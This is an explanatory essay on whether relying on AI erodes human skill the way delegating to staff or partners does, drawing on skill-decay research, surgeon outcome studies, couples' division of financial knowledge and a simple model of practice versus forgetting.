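# Does delegating thinking to AI erode skill the way delegating to people does?

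## The question and what an answer would require

People have always delegated some of their mental work to others. Ministers have speechwriters, company directors have analysts, and senior lawyers have juniors who look up precedents. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, now offers similar help to anyone with a computer. People keep a skill by practising it, and they lose some of that practice when they delegate a task. Doctors, programmers and psychologists have therefore begun to ask how reliance on AI affects human ability. Reliance on other people is an obvious comparison.

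On 18 June 2026, *Nature* published an article on the worry that AI erodes skill, which Scientific American reprinted as *Is AI ruining our skills?* It described studies of physicians and programmers who had worked with AI, and a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on it. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter named cortesoft pointed out that very wealthy people and senior executives have long had staff to do their research and write their summaries. The commenter asked whether delegating to staff erodes skill in the same way and, if AI is different, whether that is because "we have no moral or social pressure to not delegate everything".

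Most of the people who replied thought executives do lose skill. A commenter called Groxx had met former programmers who, after a few years as managers, could barely write FizzBuzz, an interview exercise that tests whether a candidate can program at all. Groxx thought AI was probably much worse, because it returns work at a speed that only the very rich could buy from people. Jensson thought delegating to AI was different because executives delegate to people who think much as they do, whereas AI thinks differently and fails at problems that people find easy. A third commenter, oooyay, saw gains as well as losses, since programmers who stopped doing low-level work lost that craft but went on to build more advanced software.

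These anecdotes include no measurements. A manager who can no longer program has also grown older, taken up other work and missed several years of new tools, so delegation is only one possible cause. In an earlier thread on the same forum, about the paper *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a manager had already suggested that managers and their subordinates are a good model for what happens to people who delegate to AI. Testing that model requires careful definitions, because writers on AI and skill use several overlapping terms.

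### What the terms mean

To delegate is to give another agent, human or AI, a task to do on one's behalf, as when a lawyer asks a junior or a chatbot to draft a contract. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind stress that the delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) separates delegation from activation on similar grounds. Someone who presses the button that starts a factory sets a system going, but does not transfer a particular function to a party who can accept it.

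Whether a chatbot can accept a task in that sense is debatable, but the answer affects skill only indirectly. The lawyer who did not draft the contract got no practice at drafting, whoever takes the blame for a bad clause. However, a lawyer who must answer for the contract has a reason to read it closely, and close reading keeps some of the skill in use.

Cognitive offloading is a wider idea than delegation. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce a task's mental demands. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Psychologists also apply the term to calculators, satellite navigation and the internet. People always offload mental work when they delegate it, but they can also offload without delegating. A notebook, for example, offloads memory without doing anything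 on its owner's behalf.

A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task well, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through using it rarely or not at all. It can happen while the person is still doing the job. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, describe a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant. The operations go well, so the surgeon has no reason to suspect that their ability to choose a technique or navigate difficult anatomy without the assistant is weakening.

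Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the learner delegated the practice that would have built it. A trainee radiologist who learns to read scans with AI may never develop the skill at spotting abnormalities that unassisted training would have built. Medical writers often add mis-skilling, which Berzin and Topol describe as adopting errors or bias from AI (*Lancet*, excerpted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, 2025).

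The executive in cortesoft's question mostly illustrates decay, since executives tend to have done the work before they had staff to do it. The human counterpart of never-skilling is more like a child who never learned to cook because the household always had a cook. One person can suffer both. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven, so a doctor with decades of experience may meet a condition for which they have no well-formed mental picture. For that condition, they are still a learner.

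Decay and never-skilling also differ in how easy they are to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026) rates decay as more visible because earlier assessments showed the person was competent. That is true for an examiner who has the old scores and takes the helper away, but not for a surgeon whose operations keep succeeding. A trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score, so only a comparison with people who trained without the helper will show what is missing.

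Deskilling has the longest history of these words and the loosest meaning. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) traces the thesis to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a 1970s book about work under capitalism. Sometimes the word describes jobs. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first defines it as a reduction in the skill level that a task requires, then turns to the erosion of doctors' own reasoning. A barcode scanner deskills the job of cashier in the first sense as soon as a shop installs it, but a cashier who used to add up prices mentally loses that skill only later, if at all. The comparison with executives concerns the loss of skill by people, whether individual workers or a whole occupation, when someone or something else takes over their work.

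### Skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities, which people conflate when they talk about AI making people stupid. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that many skills draw on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention (concentrating on one thing and ignoring the rest). A tax accountant uses working memory both at the office and to follow a conversation at dinner, but knowing how to prepare a tax return helps only with tax returns.

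Cash and colleagues expect offloading to harm skills, because people acquire and keep skills by practice. They expect basic abilities to be more resilient, mainly because people who do mental exercises meant to raise those abilities generally get better at the exercise without improving much at anything else. When training does have some effect, a review that Cash and colleagues cite attributes it mainly to people using their existing mental resources more efficiently. If hard training barely changes basic abilities, using them less may not change them much either.

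That inference is reasonable but not secure. Something that is hard to improve can still be easy to damage, as with sleep, where extra hours do little for a rested person but lost hours do a lot of harm. Cash and colleagues also point out a difficulty, since schooling does seem to go with modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open whether decades of offloading to AI, or offloading in early childhood, might have a similar impact, and what happens to people's dispositions towards thinking, or roughly their willingness to do it. Some of the strongest fears in the June discussion were of this last sort. One commenter, mellosouls, wrote of a challenge to our ability "to think deeply and widely and persistently", which is partly skill, partly capacity and partly willingness.

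If the expectation is right, the damage is confined to the skills people hand over, but that is little comfort if they hand over many. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher quoted in Scientific American, considers generative AI the first technology to automate faculties of thinking and interpretation. Someone could delegate drafting, planning and analysis all at once and lose a good part of each skill, while their working memory stayed as good as ever.

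### Three ways in which AI could differ

Suppose that delegating to people and delegating to AI both cost some skill. AI could still be worse, or better, for three separate reasons: people might delegate more to it, they might lose more skill on each task they delegate, or the same loss might matter more. A rough formula keeps these apart. Let *N* be the number of tasks of some kind that a person has to get done, *d* the share they delegate, *l* the skill they lose (or fail to gain) per delegated task, and *w* a weight for how much the skill matters. Then

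harm = *w* × *N* × *d* × *l*.

An analyst with 100 memos to write in a year might delegate 30 to a junior colleague or 90 to an AI. If each delegated memo reduces the analyst's skill by the same amount either way, delegating to the AI triples the loss simply because it takes on more memos. The formula is too simple, though, because the loss per memo, *l*, depends on how much is delegated, *d*. An analyst who still writes half the memos may keep the whole skill, in which case the first memos delegated cause no loss and the last ones cause a lot.

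Several answers in the thread, including speed, price and cortesoft's suggestion about moral and social pressure, concern how much people delegate. Human staff have limited hours, and a manager can supervise only so many of them. Economists add the costs of negotiating with a helper and checking the work. Tomašev and colleagues expect these costs to be lower with AI for routine tasks, but they note that heavy checking in high-stakes work could make a human cheaper, so AI need not increase delegation everywhere. Counting how often people use AI does not measure how much they delegate. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish their language and the other to delegate reasoning by having it generate a core argument.

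How much skill a person loses by delegating a task depends on how much of the thinking they still do. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a mathematics problem who can let the AI submit the answer, review a solution it has written, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to start. An executive has a similar range of options, from signing a finished report to arguing the problem through with the person writing it. It is not obvious whether an AI or a human helper leaves more of the thinking to the delegator. A Hacker News commenter called Retric complained that AI needs a lot of close guidance, which keeps the user mentally busy but exercises a skill that does not carry over well to other work. Another, xinayder, argued that colleagues bring a different approach to a problem, while an AI tends to confirm what its user already thinks.

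How much a loss matters depends on whether anyone will need the skill again. One commenter wrote, "We never learned how to use IBM punch cards," and few people would consider that a problem. Macnamara and colleagues think the decline of a human skill may be of little concern where AI performs almost perfectly, but matters much more where new problems keep arising, as in medicine, or where the AI may be biased, wrong or offline. Jensson's point about a different kind of mind is also relevant, because if AI fails where people would succeed, people need to keep the skills that cover those failures. Skills can also have value regardless of how reliable AI is. When someone remarked that executives have no need to think, cortesoft replied that some skills are important even if one's job never calls for them.

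### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether the kind of helper matters, an experiment would hold everything else equal. Researchers would recruit people of similar ability, test them, and randomly assign them to a human helper, an AI helper or no helper. All three groups would face the same tasks, and the two with helpers would delegate the same number of them, in the same way, and get back work of the same quality. Finally, everyone would take a test without help. Random assignment matters because people who become executives may differ from their former colleagues in ways that affect how well they keep a skill.

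The average scores on the final test are *U*₀ for the group with no helper, *U*ₕ for the group with a human helper and *U*ₐ for the group with an AI helper. If each person in the helped groups delegated *n* tasks, the loss per delegated task is (*U*₀ − *U*ₕ) / *n* with a human helper and (*U*₀ − *U*ₐ) / *n* with an AI. Hypothetical scores of 80, 70 and 70 would mean that delegation reduces skill equally with either helper. Scores of 80, 70 and 60 would mean that delegating to an AI reduces skill twice as much as delegating to a person.

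Researchers already run part of this design. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers gave 191 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant to use however they liked on the first twelve problems, then asked everyone to solve the same remaining problems without it. No group had help from a person. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such work, includes only studies with an unassisted test and a control group that had no AI, and it excludes comparisons with human tutoring. Those criteria make sense for studying how AI affects learning, but the survey cannot show whether help from a person would have had the same effect.

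The final test must measure performance, because people judge their own skills badly. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have declined and tend to play down the decline. Testing people without the helper also separates lost skill from complacency. Someone who accepts a machine's mistakes without checking may still be able to do the task, and that habit can't lower their score once the machine is gone. A low score could still reflect low effort, so the researchers would want to record how long people tried and test them again some weeks later.

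An experiment that fixes the amount delegated cannot detect one of the three possible differences, which is how much people choose to delegate. For example, it would miss that people hand three times as much to an AI as they would to a colleague, if they do. A companion experiment would let participants choose how much to delegate, with realistic costs and delays and with a colleague who might think less of them for asking. Neither experiment can show how much a loss of skill matters, since that depends on what the skill is for and how often the helper fails.

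Long-term delegation is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. An hour-long laboratory study can show whether people learned less from a set of problems, but the executives in cortesoft's question had delegated for years. A comparable experiment would have to assign working professionals to either an AI or a human helper for at least several months. In medicine, the experimenter would also have to accept that some participants might get worse at finding disease.

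## How a skill fades when someone else does the work

Psychologists were studying what happens to unused skills long before AI. Most of their research follows people who learned a skill and then stopped using it completely. Delegation is usually less drastic. A lawyer who delegates most contracts, for example, still drafts a few and reads the rest. But the research does explain what the lawyer gets from drafting a contract that is missing when someone else drafts it.

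### What practice does

A lawyer who drafts a termination clause unaided has to recall what such clauses need to cover and choose the wording. When a senior colleague strikes out a phrase or the other side finds a loophole, the lawyer sees which choice caused the trouble and chooses differently next time. With practice, the work becomes faster and takes less attention. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes the usual account of this progress, which Fitts and Posner set out in 1967. Learners first work out the rules with effort, then apply them with few errors, and finally do the task more or less automatically.

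Bjork (2016), in *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning*, reviews evidence that retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve later, and that this works substantially better than studying it again. Harder retrieval helps more, if it succeeds. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby, people learned word pairs either by reading them whole (foot, shoe) or by filling in the missing letters of the second word. They later recalled about twice as many of the pairs they had completed themselves. Most of that advantage disappeared if they had read the same pair immediately beforehand, which Jacoby attributed to their remembering the solution instead of solving the problem. Someone who reads a finished draft is similarly given a solution instead of having to work it out.

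People also learn most from correction when the attempt was their own. In a 1975 theory of motor skills that Tatel summarises, Schmidt proposed that people learn by connecting the conditions they faced, the action they chose, how it felt and how it turned out. If the same applies to drafting, a lawyer who reviews a junior's clause learns less than the junior does when it fails, because the junior chose the wording and can connect that choice with the result.

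Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's "new theory of disuse", published in 1992, explains what happens when practice stops. They distinguish a memory's storage strength, which is how firmly it is tied to everything else a person knows, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. Only retrieval strength determines whether the person can recall it now. A person's school French may have high storage strength and still be out of reach, because years of disuse have reduced its retrieval strength. High storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and makes it quicker to regain.

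On this theory, a former programmer who fails FizzBuzz after five years as a manager may still have much of the skill in storage, while a trainee who delegated every exercise has little to recover. They could score the same on an unaided test and differ only in how long they took to reach a good standard.

The Bjorks also held that access fades because people learn and practise other things, not simply because time passes. Matuschak (2023), in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition rather than time*, notes that their chapter offers no empirical support for this. If they were right, a manager who fills the freed hours with new kinds of work would lose access to the old skill faster than one who took the time off.

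### How quickly skills fade and return

Several reviews have pooled experiments in which people learned a task, stopped practicing it and were tested later. The best known is a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues. Tatel reports that it found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A loss that large would take someone from the middle of the trained group to about the bottom tenth. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, and accuracy faded more than speed. A 2013 review of workplace skills by Wang and colleagues also found that skill at mental tasks faded more, but it estimated smaller losses.

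Tatel's dissertation led to a much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, 13 months when it measured speed and 11 months when it measured a mixture. These figures apply only to skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation. People mostly hand mental work to AI, and the older reviews suggest that mental skills may fade sooner. This inference is weak because the mental tasks in those reviews included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with judging a contract.

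Some of Tatel's other findings are more encouraging for people who delegate. People generally retained skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. They also retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, though neither pattern was consistent across all the measures. People who occasionally had a chance to perform the task lost accuracy more slowly. This result is the closest to the situation of someone who delegates most of their work but still does a little.

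Tatel suspects that the estimates understate the loss. A typical test includes several attempts, and people relearn as they go, so their average score hides a poor start. In 122 of the results, people did better after a gap of more than a week than they had at the end of training. A poor start matters far more when giving CPR than when riding a bicycle.

Relearning is generally faster than learning. In a study published in 1906, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, by then aged over 80. Both had got worse, but regained their old level in less time than they had first needed. They were testing themselves on a simple task, and professionals may find it harder to return. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health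 practitioners in Australia* describes a study of US doctors assessed on re-entering practice. Only 24% were ready with little or no further education, and 69% needed a structured programme. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. Some of what they lacked may have been knowledge that was new since they left, rather than knowledge they had forgotten.

### Heart surgeons after a break

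Researchers can use hospital records to look for fading skill in experts doing real work. Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, studied 56,315 coronary bypass operations that 188 surgeons performed in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. In a bypass, the surgeon uses a piece of blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a diseased section of a heart artery. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between surgeons, so in effect it compared each surgeon's results after longer and shorter gaps between operations.

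About 2.7% of the patients died in hospital. Each extra day since the surgeon last operated raised that risk by up to 0.067 percentage points, or 2.4% in relative terms. Vedantam gives this as 70 extra deaths per 100,000 patients for each day away in *Study: Time Away Can Hurt Surgeons' Job Performance*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. An individual surgeon or hospital would probably never notice a difference that small.

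Fading skill is only one possible explanation. Hospitals might save their sickest patients for a surgeon's return, which would make breaks look more dangerous than they are. Surgeons might also start back with healthier patients, which would hide some of the danger. Hockenberry and Helmchen found no link between time away and patients' number of other illnesses or their chance of having come in with a heart attack. Surgeons also have little opportunity to select emergency patients, and among those treated by the busiest surgeons, a day away raised the risk of death by 0.398 percentage points, or 11.4%. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, although hospital records leave out much that a surgeon can see.

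Weekends are harder to rule out. The agency that supplied the data removed the day of the week to protect patients' identities, so there is no way to check whether a surgeon's first day back was often a Monday, when other problems in hospitals may have affected the results. Hockenberry and different co-authors had earlier found a similar effect in Taiwan that weekends did not explain.

Even if the break itself is to blame, it is unclear what the surgeons lost. A loss of manual skill should make treatment longer and more expensive, but costs fell by about 0.6% for each day away. Hockenberry and Helmchen infer that returning surgeons missed complications they would otherwise have noticed and treated. *The influence of summer closure on serious postoperative complications in bariatric surgery* reports a similar pattern for weight-loss operations. Serious complications were more common in the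 first month after a centre's summer closure, but operating times were shorter. The whole centre had stopped work, so the team may have been out of practice as much as the surgeon. The same could be true of some of the bypass operations.

The speed of the effect is puzzling, because retention reviews measure fading in months and these surgeons had typically been away for about two days. The effect was also, if anything, larger among the busiest surgeons, whose skill should last longest. Hockenberry and Helmchen point to factory research in which output fell by a few per cent after a one-day interruption. In the Bjorks' terms, the surgeons' retrieval strength might have dipped while their storage strength stayed high. They could equally have lapsed in concentration without losing any skill. Days since any operation mattered more than days since the last bypass, so other surgery seems to have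 helped maintain their performance.

The surgeons in this study took a short break from operating and then returned to a normal schedule. Delegation is different because someone who delegates may do a tenth of the work for years and read everything the helper produces. How their skill changes depends on how much the remaining practice offsets the forgetting.

### A worked example

A small model makes that balance easier to see. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from fitting it to data. Let *S* be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let *p* be the share of tasks they do themselves, so that they delegate 1 − *p*. Each week they gain skill from the tasks they do and lose some because of the tasks they don't:

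weekly gain = *a* × *p* × (1 − *S*)

weekly loss = *d* × (1 − *p*) × *S*

Here *a* is the speed of learning and *d* is the speed of forgetting (the earlier formula for harm used *d* for the share delegated). The gain shrinks as skill approaches its maximum, because there is less left to learn. The loss shrinks as skill approaches zero, because there is less left to forget. Skill stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

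*S* = *ap* / (*ap* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *a* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.02, so that learning is five times as fast as forgetting. Without practice, skill would halve in about eight months, within the range the 2025 review found for physical skills. Someone who does half the tasks settles at a skill level of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83. Someone who does a tenth of them settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.018), or 0.36.

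So far we have counted a delegated task as no practice, but a person who checks the helper's work gets some practice from it. If checking a task gives 0.3 times as much practice as doing it, the effective share of practice is *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). For someone who does a tenth of the tasks and checks the rest, that share is 0.37, and their skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.36.

| Share of tasks done oneself | Settled skill, no checking | Settled skill, checking the rest |
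|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| A fifth | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| A tenth | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The middle column shows that skill falls by 0.17 as delegation rises from none of the work to half, and by 0.36 as it rises from 90% to all of it. The right-hand column shows the effect of reducing the loss per delegated task. A person who delegates 90% of the work and checks all of it keeps more skill than one who delegates 80% and checks none. The formula is the same for a colleague and an AI, so the kind of helper can affect the result only by changing the formula's inputs.

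The decline is also slow. A fully skilled person who starts delegating nine tasks in ten without checking the work would still have a skill level of 0.93 after a month, so a short trial would make the arrangement look harmless. Their skill would fall to about 0.66 after six months and 0.50 after a year.

These results depend on the ratio of forgetting to learning, which is 0.2 in this example. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, derive the same formula for a fixed level of delegation but use a ratio of 2 in their diagrams. At that ratio, someone who does half the tasks without checking the others settles at 0.33 instead of 0.83. The value of 0.3 for checking is just as arbitrary. Checking every calculation in a report is much closer to doing the work than skimming it for typing errors is. The value may also fall over time, since people who have lost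 a skill are worse at checking work that requires it.

The bottom row of the table shows a more basic fault in the model. It predicts that a beginner who never did the task and only checked other people's work would eventually reach 0.68, the same level as a lapsed expert who only checked. That is hard to believe. Because the model represents skill as a single number, it cannot account for the expert's high storage strength or for relearning being faster than learning.

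Other omissions could make the model's estimates of skill loss too high or too low. The Bjorks' theory implies that people learn more from a task done after a long gap than from one done the day after the last, as long as they can still manage it, so doing one task in ten may preserve more skill than the model predicts. Related work can also help, as other operations seem to have helped the bypass surgeons. But people may keep the easy tasks and delegate the challenging ones they would have learned more from, and so lose more skill than the model predicts.

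The model also holds the share delegated fixed, and several formal models from 2026 drop that assumption. When Huang and Vishnoi let people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, two outcomes become stable, high skill with little delegation and low skill with near-total delegation. A small difference at the start can determine which one a person reaches. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict from a similar model that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of people's ability, but they estimated how fast people forget in each of four fields from a single observed decline, which is very little evidence. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, treat irreversible decline caused by AI as an unproven hypothesis.

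## What delegating to people does to skill

In his 27th letter to Lucilius, written in about 63 AD, Seneca mocks a rich Roman, Calvisius Sabinus, for delegating his learning to slaves. Sabinus kept forgetting the names of Ulysses and Achilles but wanted to seem learned, so he bought a slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets. At dinner they stayed at the foot of his couch and supplied him with verses, which he often failed to finish. A hanger-on called Satellius remarked that bookcases would have been cheaper. Sabinus still believed that "what any member of his household knew, he himself knew also", so Satellius urged the sickly man to take up wrestling, since he owned so many healthy slaves.

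Sabinus had a bad memory before he bought the slaves, so relying on them did not erode a skill he already had, but it gave him a reason not to learn any poetry. He also mistook their knowledge for his own. Seneca accepts that literary work allows outside help, and insists only that people cannot delegate the improvement of their own minds.

Hegel paid more attention to the person who does the work. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) he imagines a master who has won a struggle for recognition and now merely enjoys what a servant produces. The servant has to shape difficult materials into useful things, and comes to see their own mind in the result. The master depends on the servant for those things and even for being recognised as a master. Hegel was writing about self-consciousness and said little about skill, but his argument suggests a testable prediction that people should improve by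 doing work themselves and not by receiving what others produce.

### How couples divide what they know

Couples are useful for testing that prediction because partners often start out with similar knowledge and then split up the work. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a division of knowledge within a couple or group, in which each member knows who knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, give the example of someone who doesn't know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking their partner. Partners work out who knows what by agreeing who will handle a job, noticing what the other is good at, and remembering who heard a piece of news first. Once one partner agrees to pay the bills, the other can stop keeping track of them.

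Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. They randomly assigned people either to stay with their own partner or to work with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven categories, such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined item from each sentence. Partners could not talk while they studied, and afterwards each person separately wrote down what they remembered. The researchers told some pairs which partner should remember which categories and left the others to manage as they liked.

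Without instructions, the real couples remembered about 31 items between them and the strangers about 28, a small difference, though Wegner and colleagues elsewhere give the strangers' figure as 25. With instructions, the real couples remembered only 24 and the strangers about 30. The researchers concluded that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, which the assigned one disrupted.

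The results also show that a pair can remember more than either member by dividing knowledge. On average, both members remembered about five items, and one member alone remembered another 23. A typical pair therefore knew 28 items, but each member knew about 17. If the pair split up, each person would keep only 60% of what they had known together.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it does not prove that having a partner makes anyone remember less. When the researchers gave no instructions, people working with their own partner individually remembered slightly more than people working with a stranger. The length of the relationship made no difference, but these were students, few of whom lived with their partner. *I remember where the galaxies are* reports interviews with 39 older, long-married couples, who also described specialising and relying on each other's memory. But interviews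 cannot show what either partner would know without the other. To find that out, researchers need to test people who have depended on someone else for years.

### Who looks after the money

Household finance suits such a test because one partner often does most of it and there are standard questions about it. Ward and Lynch (2017), in *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, report several studies of how couples divide the job. They asked people how long they had been in their relationship and how much of the financial responsibility was theirs. Participants then answered 13 questions about money, according to the finance professor Derek Tharp. The relationships had lasted between one month and 49 years, according to *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, where Ward works. Eisenberg, in *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*,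 puts the number of participants at roughly 275 but doesn't say which studies they took part in.

Partners in new relationships knew about equally much about money, whoever was in charge of it. In longer relationships, people with a lot of responsibility knew more than those in new relationships, while people with little responsibility did not. It is less clear whether the delegating partners also got worse. In their summary, Ward and Lynch report only that low responsibility was not associated with any gain. Tharp describes a fall in knowledge among people with no responsibility at all, and the McCombs School of Business writes more cautiously that some may decline. As Hegel's argument would suggest, most of the gap seems to come from one partner learning while the other does not, which is closer to never-skilling than to skill decay.

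When couples split the responsibility equally, both partners knew a little more in longer relationships, but Tharp notes that these gains were much smaller than those of people in sole charge. Sharing looked better in the previous section's model, where someone who did half the tasks kept most of the skill. These couples may have shared the decisions without either partner studying the details, or people who share may differ from people who take charge.

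Ward and Lynch looked at couples early in their relationships and found that financial knowledge did not predict which partner took charge of the money. That depended on how much each partner was already doing elsewhere, so someone who did most of the laundry was less likely to take on the bills as well. They also tested two other explanations for the widening gap, and found that neither accounted for it. One was that the more knowledgeable partner had taken over the job later, and the other was that longer relationships contained different sorts of people.

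However, partners who start with equal knowledge may not be equally interested in money. Ward told the McCombs School of Business that the job also tended to go to the partner "who hated it the least", and Tharp adds that having responsibility was associated with confidence in finding financial information. Someone who dislikes money matters might avoid the job, but they would also learn little about money if they lived alone. The researchers also compared people in short relationships with people in long ones, rather than following the same people over time. Those in long relationships had grown up in different decades and had mostly been adults for longer.

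One of their experiments partly answers this objection. The researchers gave people in new couples false information about how much their partner knew about money and health. Those who believed their partner was good on health but bad with money were much more likely to learn and remember new financial information, even if they felt insecure about the subject. Because the researchers invented the feedback, a lifelong interest in money cannot easily explain the difference. The experiment shows that people learn less about a subject when they think someone else knows about it, but it was too short to show the effects of holding that belief for decades.

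In the final studies, people had to make financial decisions, such as choosing a car loan or an investment fund, without their partner. Those with less financial responsibility at home made worse choices, even when they could read expert information first. Those who had handed over the most responsibility for the longest time were the least likely to read the information. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because it suggests that delegators may fail to notice or fill gaps in their knowledge when they need to.

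Some evidence suggests that partners also learn from each other. *Financial Literacy in the Family Context* (Li, 2020) used data on 1,220 older Americans and found that people with a college-educated spouse were more likely to be financially literate. Li suggests that they may have learned from their spouse, but they may also have married someone with similar interests or had more money to manage. Still, someone who delegates to an expert they live with and talk to has opportunities to learn that someone with a distant accountant does not.

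### Learning before widowhood

Delegating the finances may do a couple no harm while they are together. According to *Relying on Your Partner for Household Money Matters Creates Vulnerability Over Time*, a University of Colorado Boulder summary of the research, only the expertise of the partner in charge affects the household's results until divorce or death leaves the other to manage alone. Women are more often left alone because they tend to outlive their husbands. Whether they catch up matters to the comparison with AI, because losing a skill does much less harm if people can learn it quickly when they need it.

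The economist Joanne Hsu argued in *Aging and Strategic Learning* (2011) that it can make sense for a wife to wait before learning about money if she will use the knowledge only after her husband dies. In Hsu's illustration, the wife values a benefit next year at 97% of the same benefit this year, and 3% of her knowledge fades or goes out of date each year. Together, these reduce the value of learning something by about 6% for each year between learning it and widowhood. Something learned twenty years before widowhood is then worth only about 30% as much to her as the same thing learned just before it. However, she cannot learn everything at once, so she should start some years ahead.

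Hsu tested this on 224 American couples who had each answered 24 true-or-false questions about finance and rated how sure they were. Only 16% of the wives said they knew more about the household's money than their husbands did, and wives scored on average 0.37 standard deviations below their husbands. But the gap was about 0.04 standard deviations smaller for each year closer a wife was to her expected widowhood. At that rate the average gap would close in a little over nine years, and the average wife was 15 years from expected widowhood. Hsu calculated that almost 80% of the wives would reach their husband's current level before they were widowed.

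The gap could also have shrunk because older husbands were getting worse. But the pattern remained when Hsu controlled for several tests of memory, reasoning and mental speed. It was also stronger among wives who did not manage the money, as expected if they were preparing to take over. A second dataset followed the same married women from 2002 to 2010. As widowhood approached, they paid more attention to the stock market and were more often right about which way it would move. These are crude measures of financial knowledge, but following the same women avoids comparing different generations.

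Many of the wives in Hsu's study may have been learning about finance for the first time rather than regaining a skill they had lost. Hsu also warns that catching up with their husbands may not be enough, because many older men know little about finance either. In other research, Hsu and a co-author found that when the partner who manages the money declines mentally, the other often takes over only well after financial problems have started.

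Hsu studied wives whose husbands were still alive. DiGiacomo, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *The business of death*, interviewed 21 Australian widows over 65 and found that many had to handle a lot of paperwork while grieving. The interviews did not include a financial test. To show that widows recover a lost skill, researchers would have to test the same women early in marriage, late in marriage and some years after their husbands died.

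The wives in Hsu's study prepared to take over the job, while the delegating partners in Ward and Lynch's study ignored information put in front of them. The difference may be whether they expected to need the knowledge. A woman whose husband is 80 can see that she may soon be in charge, but people choosing a car loan in a study can go home to a partner who will choose the real one. Both results fit the idea that people learn what they think they will need. Divorce and sudden death give little warning, so people who delegate may not have prepared for them.

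### Managers, senior doctors and consultants

Good evidence about delegation at work is much harder to find. The most relevant study would test engineers or analysts without help before some of them became managers, test them all again several years later, and compare the managers with the colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves. No one appears to have published such a study. Instead there are anecdotes, such as Groxx's about former programmers. Simply comparing managers with programmers would be misleading, since some people become managers because they were already losing interest in technical work.

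Medicine has better records. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 700,000 hospital admissions. The doctors were hospitalists, who specialise in hospital care and usually treat whoever arrives during their shift, which makes it harder for doctors and patients to choose each other. Among patients whose doctors were under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.1% among those whose doctors were 60 or over. However, death rates did not differ by the doctor's age among doctors who treated large numbers of patients.

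One explanation is that regular practice protects older doctors from decline. But doctors who treat few patients may differ in other ways, and the study did not record what they did with the rest of their time. Some may have been supervising juniors, and others doing research or working part-time, so the study cannot show how supervising affects a doctor's skill.

Supervising others probably maintains some skills better than others. A senior surgeon who watches a trainee close a wound gets no practice at suturing. But a senior physician who hears a trainee present a case can form a diagnosis before the trainee offers one, and then find out who was right. That is fairly close to diagnosing the patient directly, at least if the trainee has collected the right information.

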